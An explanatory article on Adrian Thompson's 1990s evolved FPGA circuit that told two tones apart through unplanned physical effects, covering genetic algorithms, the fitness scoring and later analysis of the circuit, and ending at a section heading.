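# Evolved circuits that used unplanned physical effects, and whether an optimiser's strategies can be foreseen

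## How a search can design something its makers did not think of

Evolutionary electronics is the design of circuits by evolutionary algorithms, which are computer programs that repeatedly vary candidate designs at random, score them and keep the better ones. An evolutionary algorithm is one kind of optimiser, meaning any process that searches among candidates for one that scores high on a given measure. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used these algorithms to design circuits on real hardware, and two of the results became well known because they worked through physical effects nobody had planned for. The two circuits came from different experiments on different hardware, though retellings often merge them. Adrian Thompson used a reconfigurable chip to evolve a circuit that tells two audio tones apart. Paul Layzell used a board of switches and transistors, and his supposed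 oscillator relayed a signal radiated by a nearby computer, as Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) recounted.

Both circuits raise the question of how far anyone can foresee what an optimiser will come up with. Answering it requires knowing something about how the search works and how engineers design circuits.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

The best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm, which the American computer scientist John Holland first described in the 1960s. The user has to supply an encoding and a fitness function. The encoding represents each candidate design as a string of bits or numbers, called its genotype. The fitness function turns the candidate's measured behaviour into a score. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward,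 left or right), so 200 bits encode a route of 100 moves. The program scores a route by letting the robot follow it and measuring how far from the exit the robot ends up.

In the simple version that Mitchell sets out, the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Generate a population of random bit strings.
2. Work out the fitness of each string.
3. Select two parents at random, with the odds in favour of fitter strings. The same string can become a parent more than once.
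4. With a set probability, cross the parents over: cut both at the same random point and swap the tails, which gives two offspring. Otherwise copy the parents unchanged.
5. Mutate the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability, such as one in a thousand.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are enough offspring to replace the old population, then go back to step 2.

Each pass is called a generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. Almost every step involves chance, so two runs on the same problem usually differ in their details.

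Modeling Commons' *Simple Genetic Algorithm*, a teaching model, searches for a string made up entirely of ones. A six-bit version is small enough to follow by hand, with each string's fitness being the number of ones it contains. A random population of four might be 110010, 001011, 100100 and 010000, with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose selection picks the first two as parents and crossover cuts them after the third bit. Joining the front of 110010 to the back of 001011 gives 110011, which scores 4. The other offspring, 001010, scores only 2 and will probably leave no descendants. If mutation then flips the third bit of 110011, the result is 111011, which scores 5, and another chance flip, of the fourth bit, would complete the string.

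The programmer who sets the all-ones problem already knows the answer, but in the robot problem the programmer knows only how to score an answer and may not know what a good route looks like. The algorithm runs the same way in both cases because the score is the only information it gets about the task.

The programmer also cannot list the candidates in advance, except in toy problems. Mitchell describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy took 70 bits to write down, so there were 2<sup>70</sup> possible strategies, or about a thousand billion billion. His population held twenty at a time.

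Watching the scores doesn't always help either, because a mutation can matter long before it changes the score. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) gives the example of a two-bit genotype that scores 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A mutation from 00 to 01 doesn't change the score, but it leaves the genotype one flip away from 11 instead of two. In long genotypes, such neutral mutations can form paths that run far through the space of possible designs. A population can drift along one of these paths with no visible progress and end up with designs quite different from those it started with.

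### Logic gates are amplifiers

The Sussex work needed hardware that a program could rewire thousands of times. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose logic cells and connections depend on bits loaded into its memory. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes one model, the Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1). The bits in memory determine each cell's function, which neighbours it takes its inputs from and what it sends on.

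The XC6216 suits a genetic algorithm very well. Its configuration is already a string of bits, so it can serve directly as the genotype. Every internal connection runs in only one direction, so no configuration can join two outputs together and damage the chip. A program can therefore load random strings without checking them first.

The cells are analogue circuits that engineers treat as digital. Thompson explains that a logic gate is a small group of transistors with high gain, so a slight change in the input voltage produces a large swing in the output voltage. The output therefore spends nearly all its time at the top or bottom of its range, and engineers label those two levels 1 and 0. But it still passes through the voltages in between every time it switches.

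"This cell computes AND" is thus a design abstraction, a simplified description that holds only while designers follow certain rules. An easy way to break the rules is to connect the output of a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, back to its own input. In the logic diagram this is a contradiction, because the output has to be 1 if it is 0, and 0 if it is 1. In a real circuit, the gate's voltage may settle between the two levels or, in a longer loop with an odd number of such gates, swing back and forth. How fast it swings depends on switching delays and on stray capacitance between wires. Stray capacitance is a parasitic effect, an unintended electrical property of a real part that the logic diagram does not show.

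Digital designers mostly avoid such behaviour by using a clock, a shared signal that ticks at regular intervals. Between ticks, a gate's output can vary in any way, as long as it has settled at 0 or 1 by the time the next tick passes the result on. This makes feedback loops harmless, because a signal can go round only once per tick. Some designs use local signals between parts of the circuit instead of a shared clock. Thompson and colleagues state the general principle that designers must prevent anything their model leaves out from influencing the finished circuit. Otherwise the model's predictions will be wrong.

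### Designing by prediction and designing by measurement

Clocks are one example of how engineers in every field restrict their designs so that they can understand them. To design a circuit on paper without restrictions, Thompson argues, a person would have to solve the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it at every stage of the work. Nobody can do this, so designers break the system into parts small enough to understand one by one. They restrict how the parts can affect each other, so that each part behaves in the whole circuit as it did alone. They then use the finished parts as building blocks and repeat the process one level up, from transistors to gates, from gates to adders and memories, and on to whole processors.

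All of this lets the designer predict what a circuit will do before it is built, which is possible only for circuits with a tidy structure. A search that builds and measures each candidate doesn't need to predict its behaviour, so the circuits don't need that structure. The search can try feedback loops with no clock, or parts that interfere with each other, and keep whatever scores well. Thompson and his colleagues called this unconstrained evolution.

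Engineers using conventional design methods never look at most possible circuits. Thompson (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, divided the case for evolution into three hypotheses: that conventional methods stay within limited regions of the space of possible circuits, that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the rest, and that in practice they can find designs there that are in some sense better. He reported the first two as true. He called the third only a good working hypothesis, with practically useful circuits "in sight".

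An early robot experiment gives some idea of how much the restrictions limit a circuit. Thompson and colleagues wanted a two-wheeled robot with two sonars to stay away from the walls of a small arena. A conventional controller would use timers to measure the sonar echoes, a clocked circuit to turn the measurements into motor speeds, and two more circuits to turn the speeds into pulses for the motors. Thompson's team left out the timers and the pulse circuits, so the evolved circuit received the raw echoes and drove the motors directly. They also put the clock into the genotype, so the algorithm could vary the clock's speed and which signals waited for a tick. After 35 generations the robot avoided walls well, using 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit).

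For comparison, they made three runs in which every signal had to wait for the clock, as a designer would require, and all three failed. Three runs in which no signal waited produced robots that recognisably avoided walls, though much less well than the mixed design. Three runs of each kind is few, and a different clocked architecture might have done better. Still, the usual rules would have excluded the mixed design, and its makers had trouble following it even once they had it. They wrote that a reader could check that the circuit diagram was consistent with what the robot did, but would have found it very hard to predict the robot's behaviour from it.

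### Real hardware and simulated hardware

Intrinsic evolution, a term that Thompson and colleagues credit to Hugo de Garis, runs every candidate on real hardware and scores its physical behaviour. Extrinsic evolution scores a simulation of each candidate instead. Simulation is the obvious choice where no suitable reconfigurable device exists, but accurately simulating semiconductor physics often takes too much computing time to be practical.

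Whether candidates are tested in a simulator or on a real chip also determines which effects a search can use. A simulator contains only the physics its programmers wrote into it, plus any mistakes they made. If they left out stray capacitance, no candidate can score higher by using it. A real chip has stray capacitance whether or not anyone thought of it, and a candidate that happens to benefit from it scores higher.

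One experiment can combine real hardware with simulation. In the robot work, the evolving circuit was physical and drove real motors, but the wheels spun in the air while a program calculated where the robot would have gone and supplied the matching sonar echoes. The search could therefore use any quirk of the circuit, but only those features of the room that the programmers had modelled.

A simulated experiment in the same paper shows how readily a search uses whatever physics is available to it. Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 logic gates with no clock, giving each gate a fixed delay chosen at random between 1 and 5 billionths of a second. The goal was a regular signal at 1 kHz, a thousand cycles a second, which is extremely slow for such fast gates. The best circuit in the first random population ran at about 18 MHz. By generation 40, the best ran at about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times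 slower, and fitness was still rising when they stopped the run to save computing time. The circuit used the gates' timing, the only analogue property the simulator modelled.

### Two levels of foresight

The researchers had set up the experiment to find out whether fast gates could produce a slow rhythm without a clock or any large component to slow them down, so they had that general possibility in mind. They learned how the circuit did it only afterwards, by probing its internal signals. Different parts of the circuit produced trains of spikes at slightly different frequencies, and these beat against each other, as two slightly mistuned strings do, to give a much slower rhythm.

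People can therefore foresee an optimiser's solution at two levels. They might expect a general kind of strategy, such as a circuit using stray physical properties, or they might predict the particular strategy, including which property the circuit will use and how. Someone can easily foresee the general kind without foreseeing the particular strategy, and much of the argument over whether anyone could have predicted a given result depends on which level people have in mind.

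The Sussex group published a forecast of the first sort before Thompson published the tone detector. When they changed the gate delays in the simulated oscillator to new random values, the oscillator did no better than a randomly generated circuit, so it had depended on the exact delays present while it evolved. From this, Thompson and colleagues predicted that a circuit evolved on a real chip would use "all of the detailed physics of the hardware". They listed time delays, parasitic capacitance, cross-talk between wires, the behaviour of gates caught between 0 and 1, and "other low-level characteristics".

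So evolved circuits' use of stray physics was foreseen, but only in general terms. A list that ends in "other low-level characteristics" is hard to prove wrong, and it doesn't identify which effect will matter in which circuit or which cells of the chip will be involved.

A forecast this loose can still be useful. Thompson and colleagues used theirs to recommend varying the chip, the temperature and the supply voltage while scoring candidates, if the circuit has to work on more than one chip or in a warmer room. A design that depends on the peculiarities of one chip will then score badly, even if the experimenter never finds out which peculiarities it used. The experimenter still has to know which conditions to vary, because a circuit can rely on anything that stays the same through every test, including things in the laboratory that nobody has thought of as part of the experiment.

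## The circuit that told two tones apart without a clock

Thompson and his colleagues based their forecast about stray physics on simulated gates. In a 1996 conference paper, Thompson reported an experiment on a real chip, which he described as the first to evolve an FPGA configuration by running every candidate on the chip itself. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells, with no clock and no components outside the chip.

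### A corner of the chip

The chip was a pre-release XC6216. Thompson gave the algorithm a corner of 10 by 10 cells, about 2.4 per cent of the 4,096 on the chip, and set the rest to output a constant value. Before the experiment, he fixed the points where the tone would enter the corner and where the answer would come out. He did not use the chip's longer wires, which span 4, 16 or 64 cells, so a signal could cross the corner only by passing from neighbour to neighbour.

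Eighteen bits describe each cell. A cell has one output towards each of its four neighbours, and each output carries either the result of the cell's own logic function or a signal arriving from one of the other three sides. Choosing among four options takes two bits, so the four outputs use eight. The remaining ten set the logic function and the neighbours that supply its inputs. A cell can therefore compute something from two neighbours' signals while passing a third neighbour's signal straight across.

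The 1,800-bit genotype lists the cells row by row, from the bottom of the corner to the top, so a child produced by crossover gets its lower rows from one parent and its upper rows from the other.

### Why the tones are hard to tell apart

The tones were square waves, which jump between two voltages and stay flat in between. Both tones used the same two voltages, so at any given instant the input looks the same whichever tone is playing. Only the length of the flat stretches differs. They last about half a millisecond in the 1 kHz tone and a twentieth of a millisecond in the 10 kHz tone. (The exact frequencies were 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, which were easier to generate.)

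Each cell passes on a change in less than 5 billionths of a second, so a flat stretch lasts at least 100,000 cell delays in the slow tone and at least 10,000 in the fast one. A signal that went through all 100 cells in turn would take at most half a millionth of a second, or 1 per cent of the shorter stretch. Unless feedback or some slow physical process keeps something changing inside it, the circuit will settle long before the next jump, and into the same state for both tones.

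The journalist Taubes, in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, compared the task to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch, and without counting. Everything in the circuit that could serve as a timer does run far too fast, though the comparison exaggerates this a little, since a second hand goes round about half a million times in a year.

Thompson pointed out that the task would be trivial with ordinary parts. A resistor and a capacitor could filter the tones by frequency. Thompson deliberately left out the clock, because with one, as *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) explains, a designer could count the ticks between peaks of the input and would get ten times as many for the slow tone.

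The search might still have built a clock. The simplest kind is a ring oscillator, a loop of cells in which a signal flips each time it goes round. According to Davidson, Thompson thought this unlikely because it would need far more than 100 cells. A rough calculation supports him. At 5 billionths of a second per cell, a ring slow enough to match the 10 kHz tone needs about 10,000 cells, more than twice as many as the whole chip has. A ring of about 100 cells would run at roughly 1 MHz. On a faster modern chip, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, linked all the logic blocks in the central column into a ring that ran at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz, nearly a thousand times the frequency of the faster tone.

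### What people expected

"Many people thought this would not be possible," Thompson wrote of the task. He did not say who they were or why they thought so, though one obvious reason is the arithmetic of delays. There was also some evidence that it might be possible, because the group's simulated oscillator had already got down to about 4 kHz, which lies between the two tones. However, the oscillator only had to produce a slow rhythm, not recognise one.

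Later accounts describe the doubt differently from Thompson's. Davidson wrote that the task appeared impossible for a human designer, and Whitley and colleagues wrote that people thought it impossible with so few resources. In his own sentence, written after the result was known, Thompson recalled doubt about whether the search would succeed at all.

Thompson expected success to come from physics that designers normally ignore. He had written in an earlier report, *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, that evolving real hardware makes it possible to exploit a chip's semiconductor physics. He set up the tone experiment to allow this. "I allow evolution to write all the design rules," he told Taubes. Nothing in the genotype or the score required cells to act as digital gates.

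He had therefore foreseen the kind of strategy, and had thought one particular strategy, the ring oscillator, unlikely. None of these accounts includes a guess, made beforehand, about how 100 cells would measure a millisecond. The doubters expected the search to find nothing, which is a different mistake from expecting the wrong type of solution.

### Scoring circuits that barely work

To test a candidate, the computer reset the chip to clear anything left over from the previous candidate, then loaded the 1,800 bits. A tone generator played ten half-second bursts with no gaps, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz. The order was random and changed with every test, so a circuit could not score by switching its output on a fixed schedule.

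An analogue integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, started from zero at the beginning of each burst. Its reading at the end was therefore a measure of the circuit's average output voltage during that burst. Thompson combined the ten readings like this:

fitness = <sup>1</sup>/<sub>10</sub> × | k<sub>1</sub> × (sum of i<sub>t</sub> over the five 1 kHz bursts) − k<sub>2</sub> × (sum of i<sub>t</sub> over the five 10 kHz bursts) |

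Here i<sub>t</sub> is the integrator's reading for burst number t. The first sum is large if the output is high during the slow tone, and the second is large if it is high during the fast one. The second sum is subtracted from the first, so a circuit scores only if its average output differs between the tones. The vertical bars drop the minus sign from a negative result, so a circuit can go high for either tone as long as it goes low for the other. Thompson allowed either arrangement because solutions are easier to find when there are more of them. The factor of one tenth only changes the scale.

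The constants, k<sub>1</sub> = 1/30730.746 and k<sub>2</sub> = 1/30527.973, scale readings in the tens of thousands down to small numbers. They differ to correct for the integrator, which responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. A circuit that simply connects its input to its output ought to score zero, because its output is high half the time whichever tone is playing. The ratio of the constants implies that a 1 kHz tone copied this way read about 0.66 per cent higher than a copied 10 kHz tone.

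With both constants set to 1, this tiny error gave the useless copying circuits a score, and the search could not get past them. They were local optima, designs that score better than any small variation on them even though much better designs exist. Thompson measured the error and chose the constants to cancel it.

The copying circuits were a small example of an evaluator exploit, a solution that earns its score through a flaw in the scoring or simulation, without doing the intended task. This one was easy to recognise because Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output pin throughout the experiment, and a copied input is obvious on the screen.

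An earlier scoring method failed for the opposite reason, because it gave too little credit. It registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0, so 4.9 volts and 4.6 volts scored the same. A circuit whose output drops by a fraction of a volt during one of the tones has begun to respond to the difference between them, which that method missed but the average voltage shows. Taubes explained that Thompson needed a test on which one circuit could do "slightly less abysmally" than another.

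Whitley and colleagues had a similar problem when they revived this type of experiment. Most random circuits on their chip scored exactly zero, often because nothing connected to the output pin. They first had to try random circuits, usually a few dozen, until one scored above zero, and then built their starting population from it.

Thompson left the circuit's design to the algorithm, but he had to work out by trial and error how to score it. He wrote that developing a suitable test can itself be a "non-trivial task".

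### A quarter of a million tests

The search was a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It copied the best string in each generation unchanged into the next, a practice called elitism, and filled the other 49 places by breeding.

A string's expected number of offspring fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and the best string averaged twice as many as the middle one. Only the order of the scores mattered, so a string far ahead of the rest got no more offspring than one just ahead. Crossover happened with a probability of 0.7. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string, or about one bit in 670, and left roughly one string in fifteen unchanged.

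Thompson chose the mutation rate partly from a theory by his Sussex colleague Inman Harvey and partly by experimenting. Harvey's theory concerns populations whose members are already nearly identical, as Thompson's soon were. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places on average, but the strings in the tone experiment had grown alike, into something like a species, before their scores began to rise. Thompson noted that this went against conventional thinking about genetic algorithms.

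Harvey and Thompson (1996), in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, found that the population travelled far through the space of possible genotypes as a tight cluster, even after its members had become alike. They suggested that neutral mutations, which do not change a circuit's score, may have been crucial to this. If so, much of what led to the final circuit did not show in the scores.

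The experiment tested 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, for a total of 250,000 tests. Each test used ten half-second bursts of tone and lasted five seconds, so the tests alone took 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. Thompson said the whole experiment took two to three weeks, most of it spent playing tones. He worked on another project in the meantime.

The 1,800 bits allow 2<sup>1800</sup> configurations, a number with 542 digits. The search tested at most 250,000 of them, and actually fewer, because some strings passed unchanged from one generation to the next.

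The size of the search space doesn't by itself make a result hard to foresee. An 1,800-bit version of the all-ones problem has as many candidates as the chip has configurations, but its answer is obvious because each bit adds to the score independently. On the chip, each bit's effect depends on the other bits and on the electrical properties of the silicon.

### How the output changed

Thompson photographed the oscilloscope screen at intervals, which gives a record of the best circuit's output at different stages of the search.

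| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady +5 V | Steady +5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady +5 V | Not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
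| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 V, with rare spikes in the output | +5 V, with rare spikes in the output |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady +5 V |

None of the 50 random circuits at the start could do the task. The best of them put out a steady 5 volts and scored slightly above zero, which Thompson put down to noise. The constants in the scoring formula may also have contributed, because they differ by 0.66 per cent. This gives a steady high output a tiny score even with perfect measurements, while a steady 0 volts scores zero.

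By generation 220 the best circuit mostly copied its input, but the high parts of the output wave looked blurred on the screen. Thompson found a ripple there that was too fast for the chip's gates to switch fully between 0 and 1, so the voltage wobbled slightly below its normal high level. A plain copy scores zero under the formula, so any real advantage the circuit had must have come from small departures from a copy, such as this ripple. A diagram of logic gates cannot represent the ripple. After another 100 generations the output looked much the same, except that it sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts when it should have been high.

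The first obvious progress came by generation 650, when the output stayed high for most of the slow tone but still followed the fast one up and down. A copied tone is high half the time, so such a circuit can earn about half of the full score. By generation 1,100 this behaviour was nearly perfect, with the output almost steady at 5 volts during the slow tone.

By generation 1,400 the tidy output had given way to one that was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast tone, with irregular shapes in both. The score depends only on average voltages, and a ragged signal that is mostly low has a lower average than a clean copy. The new behaviour could therefore score above one half, which was the old behaviour's limit, even though it might look worse on a screen.

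The waveforms kept getting stranger as the scores improved. Thompson wrote that those at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". He explained that the cells were no longer doing logic. The search kept whatever their transistors did when the configuration joined the cells in loops.

By generation 2,800 the output had reversed and was now low for the slow tone and high for the fast one. A single mutation that inverted the final signal could have caused this. It would have left the score almost unchanged, because the score depends on the size of the difference, not its sign.

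The photograph from generation 3,500 shows exactly the output Thompson wanted, but the circuit still produced occasional spikes, too rare for the camera to catch. These disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search for about 900 more generations and saw no further change in the best circuit's behaviour.

Thompson could follow the circuit's behaviour at every stage, but one stage gave little indication of the next. An observer who saw the neat half-solution at generation 1,100 would have had no reason to expect the ragged waveforms of generation 1,400. The oscilloscope was attached only to the output pin, so it could not show what was happening inside the circuit.

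### The finished circuit

Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. When the input changed from one tone to the other, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay that he could see. The search had done what Thompson said many people thought impossible. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered to how the circuit worked.

The circuit also separated high tones from low ones at frequencies that weren't used during the search. At the temperature at which it evolved, it gave a steady 5 volts for every tested frequency above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz. In between, the output pulsed, and it spent a larger share of the time at 0 volts as the frequency fell.

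In later work, Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart. Davidson opens his article with that circuit, and some of what people remember about the tone detector may come from it. The 1996 experiment used only the two tones.

The evidence that the circuit works is stronger than the evidence that a human could not have designed it. Taubes reported Thompson's estimate that a human design without a clock would need 10 to 100 times as many logic elements. In his own paper, Thompson said only that a human designer would probably need significantly more silicon, and he added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He did not report a conventional design for comparison. Instead of building a 10,000-cell ring, for instance, a clever designer could feed the output of a short, fast ring through thirteen stages that each halve its frequency,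 which would slow it down 8,192 times. Whether a complete tone detector of that kind could fit into 100 cells is an open question, and the fact that the search found a different design does not settle it.

It is also unclear how often the search would succeed. Thompson described one full run, which followed failed attempts with cruder scoring. A second run with different random strings might have produced a similar circuit, a different one, or none.

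Other researchers soon lost the means to find out because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, as Whitley and colleagues recount. Unusually, Xilinx had published what every configuration bit did. Manufacturers then moved to secret and encrypted formats, so nobody could evolve the bits directly. In 2015, engineers presented a full description of the format of another chip, the Lattice iCE40, which they had reverse engineered.

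Whitley and colleagues used that chip to evolve two simpler circuits without a clock, one that made its output voltage swing as widely as possible and one that produced pulses at a set frequency. The pulse circuit reached its target frequency within 100 generations, though the frequency fluctuated by up to 100 Hz. Their results show that this kind of search works on a second type of chip, but we can't use them to judge how repeatable the tone detector was, because a pulse generator doesn't have to recognise anything in its input.

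## What analysis found out about the tone circuit

The 1,800 bits completely described Thompson's finished circuit, so he could draw all of it on one page. The drawing showed a tangle of feedback loops with no obvious division into parts, and it did not show how the circuit told the tones apart. He began his analysis by finding out which cells the circuit needed.

### Fixing cells one at a time

Thompson first drew only the cells and wires that lay on a path to the output, about half of the total. He included even inputs that a cell's logic function ignored. These should have had no effect, but nobody knew exactly how the cells behaved in feedback loops without a clock.

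A path to the output shows only that a cell could matter. To find out which cells did, Thompson wrote a program that clamped them, meaning that it held the output of a cell's logic function at a constant 0 or 1. (Signals from one neighbour to another could still pass through a clamped cell.) The program repeated three steps:

1. Pick a cell at random and clamp it to a random value.
2. Measure the circuit's fitness.
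3. If the fitness has dropped, release the cell. Otherwise leave it clamped.

The tests were longer than those used during evolution, so the program could detect smaller losses, but it still missed some. Several cells in the top-left corner had so little influence that clamping any one of them made no measurable difference, but clamping all of them clearly harmed the circuit. Thompson checked these cases by hand, adding a clamp and then watching the oscilloscope for several minutes to see whether the clamp caused an occasional spike.

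Thompson was left with 32 cells that he could not clamp without harming the circuit. He suggested that the number might be small because genetic algorithms like his can favour designs that most mutations don't harm. By a rough calculation, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string, about 7 per cent of offspring would escape damage if every bit mattered, compared with about 42 per cent if only the bits of 32 cells mattered.

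Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Thompson shaded them grey in his diagram, and they became known as the grey cells. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response to a change of tone. Another grey cell, at the bottom right, carried two signals that the circuit used, but the output of its own logic function was not connected to anything. Clamping that unused output still badly damaged the circuit's performance.

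The grey cells therefore had to affect their neighbours in some way that wasn't in the wiring diagram. Thompson first guessed that they did so through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage or current in one wire disturbs another wire nearby.

### Thirty-two cells or thirty-seven?

Popular accounts often give a different number. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) puts the number of cells in use at 37, five of them disconnected from the rest. The figure probably comes from adding two numbers given by Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output but were still needed.

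In Thompson's paper, however, the 32 cells are those left after he had clamped as many as possible. They already include the grey cells, which could not be clamped without harm. If five were grey, the other 27 had a wired path to the output.

The retellings also exaggerate the effect of the grey cells. According to Damn Interesting, disabling any one of the five made the chip unable to tell the tones apart. Thompson found that disabling one of them severely impaired the circuit, but disabling any of the others caused only minor faults.

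According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, Thompson disabled the disconnected elements because he mistakenly assumed this would make no difference. The anecdote has some basis, because he left these elements out of his first drawing as parts that could not possibly affect the output. But his clamping program tested cells whether or not they had a path to the output, which is how he found the grey ones.

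### Tools for an unfamiliar circuit

Knowing which cells mattered didn't explain how they measured time. In 1997 Thompson told Davidson that the feedback loops probably produced delayed and altered copies of the input, which interfered with the original. He added, "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works."

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much fuller analysis in 1999. They mainly wanted to know whether engineers could trust such a strange circuit even if some of its workings remained unexplained.

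An evolved circuit may have no parts with separate jobs, so Thompson and Layzell thought analysing one could be more like neuroscience than ordinary electronics. Watching the input and output during normal operation wouldn't tell them much, because any circuit that does the task well looks much the same from outside. They had to look inside the circuit or put it in conditions it had not evolved to handle.

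An analyst can study an evolved circuit by feeding in unusual signals, changing the temperature or supply voltage, measuring internal signals, simulating the circuit, or rebuilding it from other components. Power consumption and radio emissions give indirect evidence of activity inside a chip. An early ancestor may show a mechanism more clearly than the final circuit does, and comparing slightly different circuits from the same population may reveal what they have in common.

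Measuring internal signals can change how the circuit behaves. A probe adds an electrical load, which can change the signal or stop the circuit from working. On a chip, the analyst also has to run an extra connection from the cell to an outside pin, and that connection may disturb other cells on the way.

### What the logic diagram could explain

At frequencies between the two tones, the output pulsed between high and low without resting at intermediate voltages. Thompson and Layzell therefore thought digital logic might describe at least some of the circuit, so they drew it as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate.

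The diagram contained several loops with no clock, so logic alone was unlikely to explain everything. But it also contained many gates in which one input can determine the output by itself. For instance, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. If such a gate is part of a loop, the 0 stops signals from going round.

Thompson and Layzell divided the circuit diagram into three parts, A, B and C. When the input goes high, fixed values spread from gate to gate through A and B and break every loop in them. Within 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), all the gates in A and B settle at constant values, which they hold until the input goes low again.

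Part C produces the circuit's output. Its central component is a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two inputs. While part B is static, the multiplexer selects its own output, fed back through an even number of inversions. The inversions cancel out, so the same value returns about every 9 nanoseconds. A loop like this can oscillate for a while, but it is most stable when it holds a constant 0 or 1.

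The output changed only after the input went from high to low. Thompson and Layzell then tried single high pulses instead of continuous tones. A short pulse made the output go high, more short pulses left it there, and one long pulse brought it back down. The output reached the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, sometimes after a brief oscillation. The length of the low stretches made no difference, as long as the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after the pulse.

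The circuit recognised tones by measuring the length of single pulses. Nobody had asked for this, and the fitness function did not reward it separately, because every test used regular tones. Because the circuit measured only single pulses, a slow tone with very short high stretches would presumably register as the fast tone.

The circuit's response to other frequencies roughly shows the pulse length at which its output changes. Thompson had found a steady output below 1.6 kHz and above 4.5 kHz. A square wave is high for half of each cycle, so these limits correspond to pulses of about 310 and 110 microseconds (millionths of a second). Between those lengths, the output could be high or low.

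### A timer with nothing moving in it

The logic diagram made the circuit more puzzling. Parts A and B stop changing after 20 nanoseconds, while the slow tone's pulse lasts 500 microseconds and the fast tone's lasts 50. The output loop in part C also appeared static. So for more than 99.9 per cent of either pulse, nothing in the circuit seemed to change, yet its response depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

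If we slowed everything down so that the reset took one second, the circuit would then stand still for about 42 minutes during a short pulse and nearly seven hours during a long one. The output would be correct ten seconds after the pulse ended.

Thompson and Layzell suspected at first that they had missed some activity, and they looked for it in several ways. One was to measure the chip's power consumption, because gates of this type use most of their power when their voltages change. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse.

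The researchers also connected many of the internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Some of these connections disturbed the circuit or stopped it from working. But in every feedback loop, they observed at least one signal while the circuit was still measuring pulses correctly, and they saw no activity during a pulse.

That left the possibility of glitches, pulses so short that they might circulate inside the chip but fade before reaching the pin. Thompson and Layzell used two spare cells to build a glitch-catcher, a small circuit that changes state when a brief pulse reaches it and stays changed. It detected nothing in any of the loops. A glitch was also unlikely to be the timer because, to last through even the short pulse, it would have to go round a 9-nanosecond loop more than 5,000 times without fading or growing into a normal signal.

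Each of these tests has weaknesses. A connection to a pin can suppress the effect it is meant to reveal, and a glitch-catcher misses glitches below a certain strength. But the tests have different weaknesses, and they all gave the same result.

Thompson and Layzell next tried to reproduce the circuit away from the chip. They simulated it with many different values for the signal delays and stray capacitances, but it never did the task. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds after the input went high, as the logic diagram predicted. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, imitating how the FPGA's cells work, and matched the relative delays. This version also failed to tell pulses apart and showed no activity while the input was high.

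The failed simulation alone would be weak evidence, since no one can try every combination of delays and capacitances. But the hardware copy, made of real transistors with their own stray properties, also failed. The two failures suggest that the timing depended on something particular to how the FPGA was made.

### The ancestor that first responded to frequency

Thompson and Layzell searched the saved results of the evolutionary run and found the earliest circuit that responded to the input's frequency at all. It was much easier to understand than the final one. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated steadily at one of two frequencies, depending on whether the pulse had been long or short.

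The circuit's immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, regardless of pulse length. Some change between the two circuits had therefore made the later one respond to pulse length, but their logic diagrams were identical. They differed in details such as which neighbouring cell supplied an input that a cell's logic function ignored.

The source of an ignored input doesn't matter in a logic diagram, but in the real chip it still affects which wires and transistors are in electrical contact. Thompson had been right in 1996 not to rule out inputs that should have had no effect.

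The comparison was further evidence against circulating glitches. Both circuits had the same feedback loops, built from the same cells in the same way, so a difference in the loops could not explain why only one circuit responded to the length of a pulse.

### What they could explain

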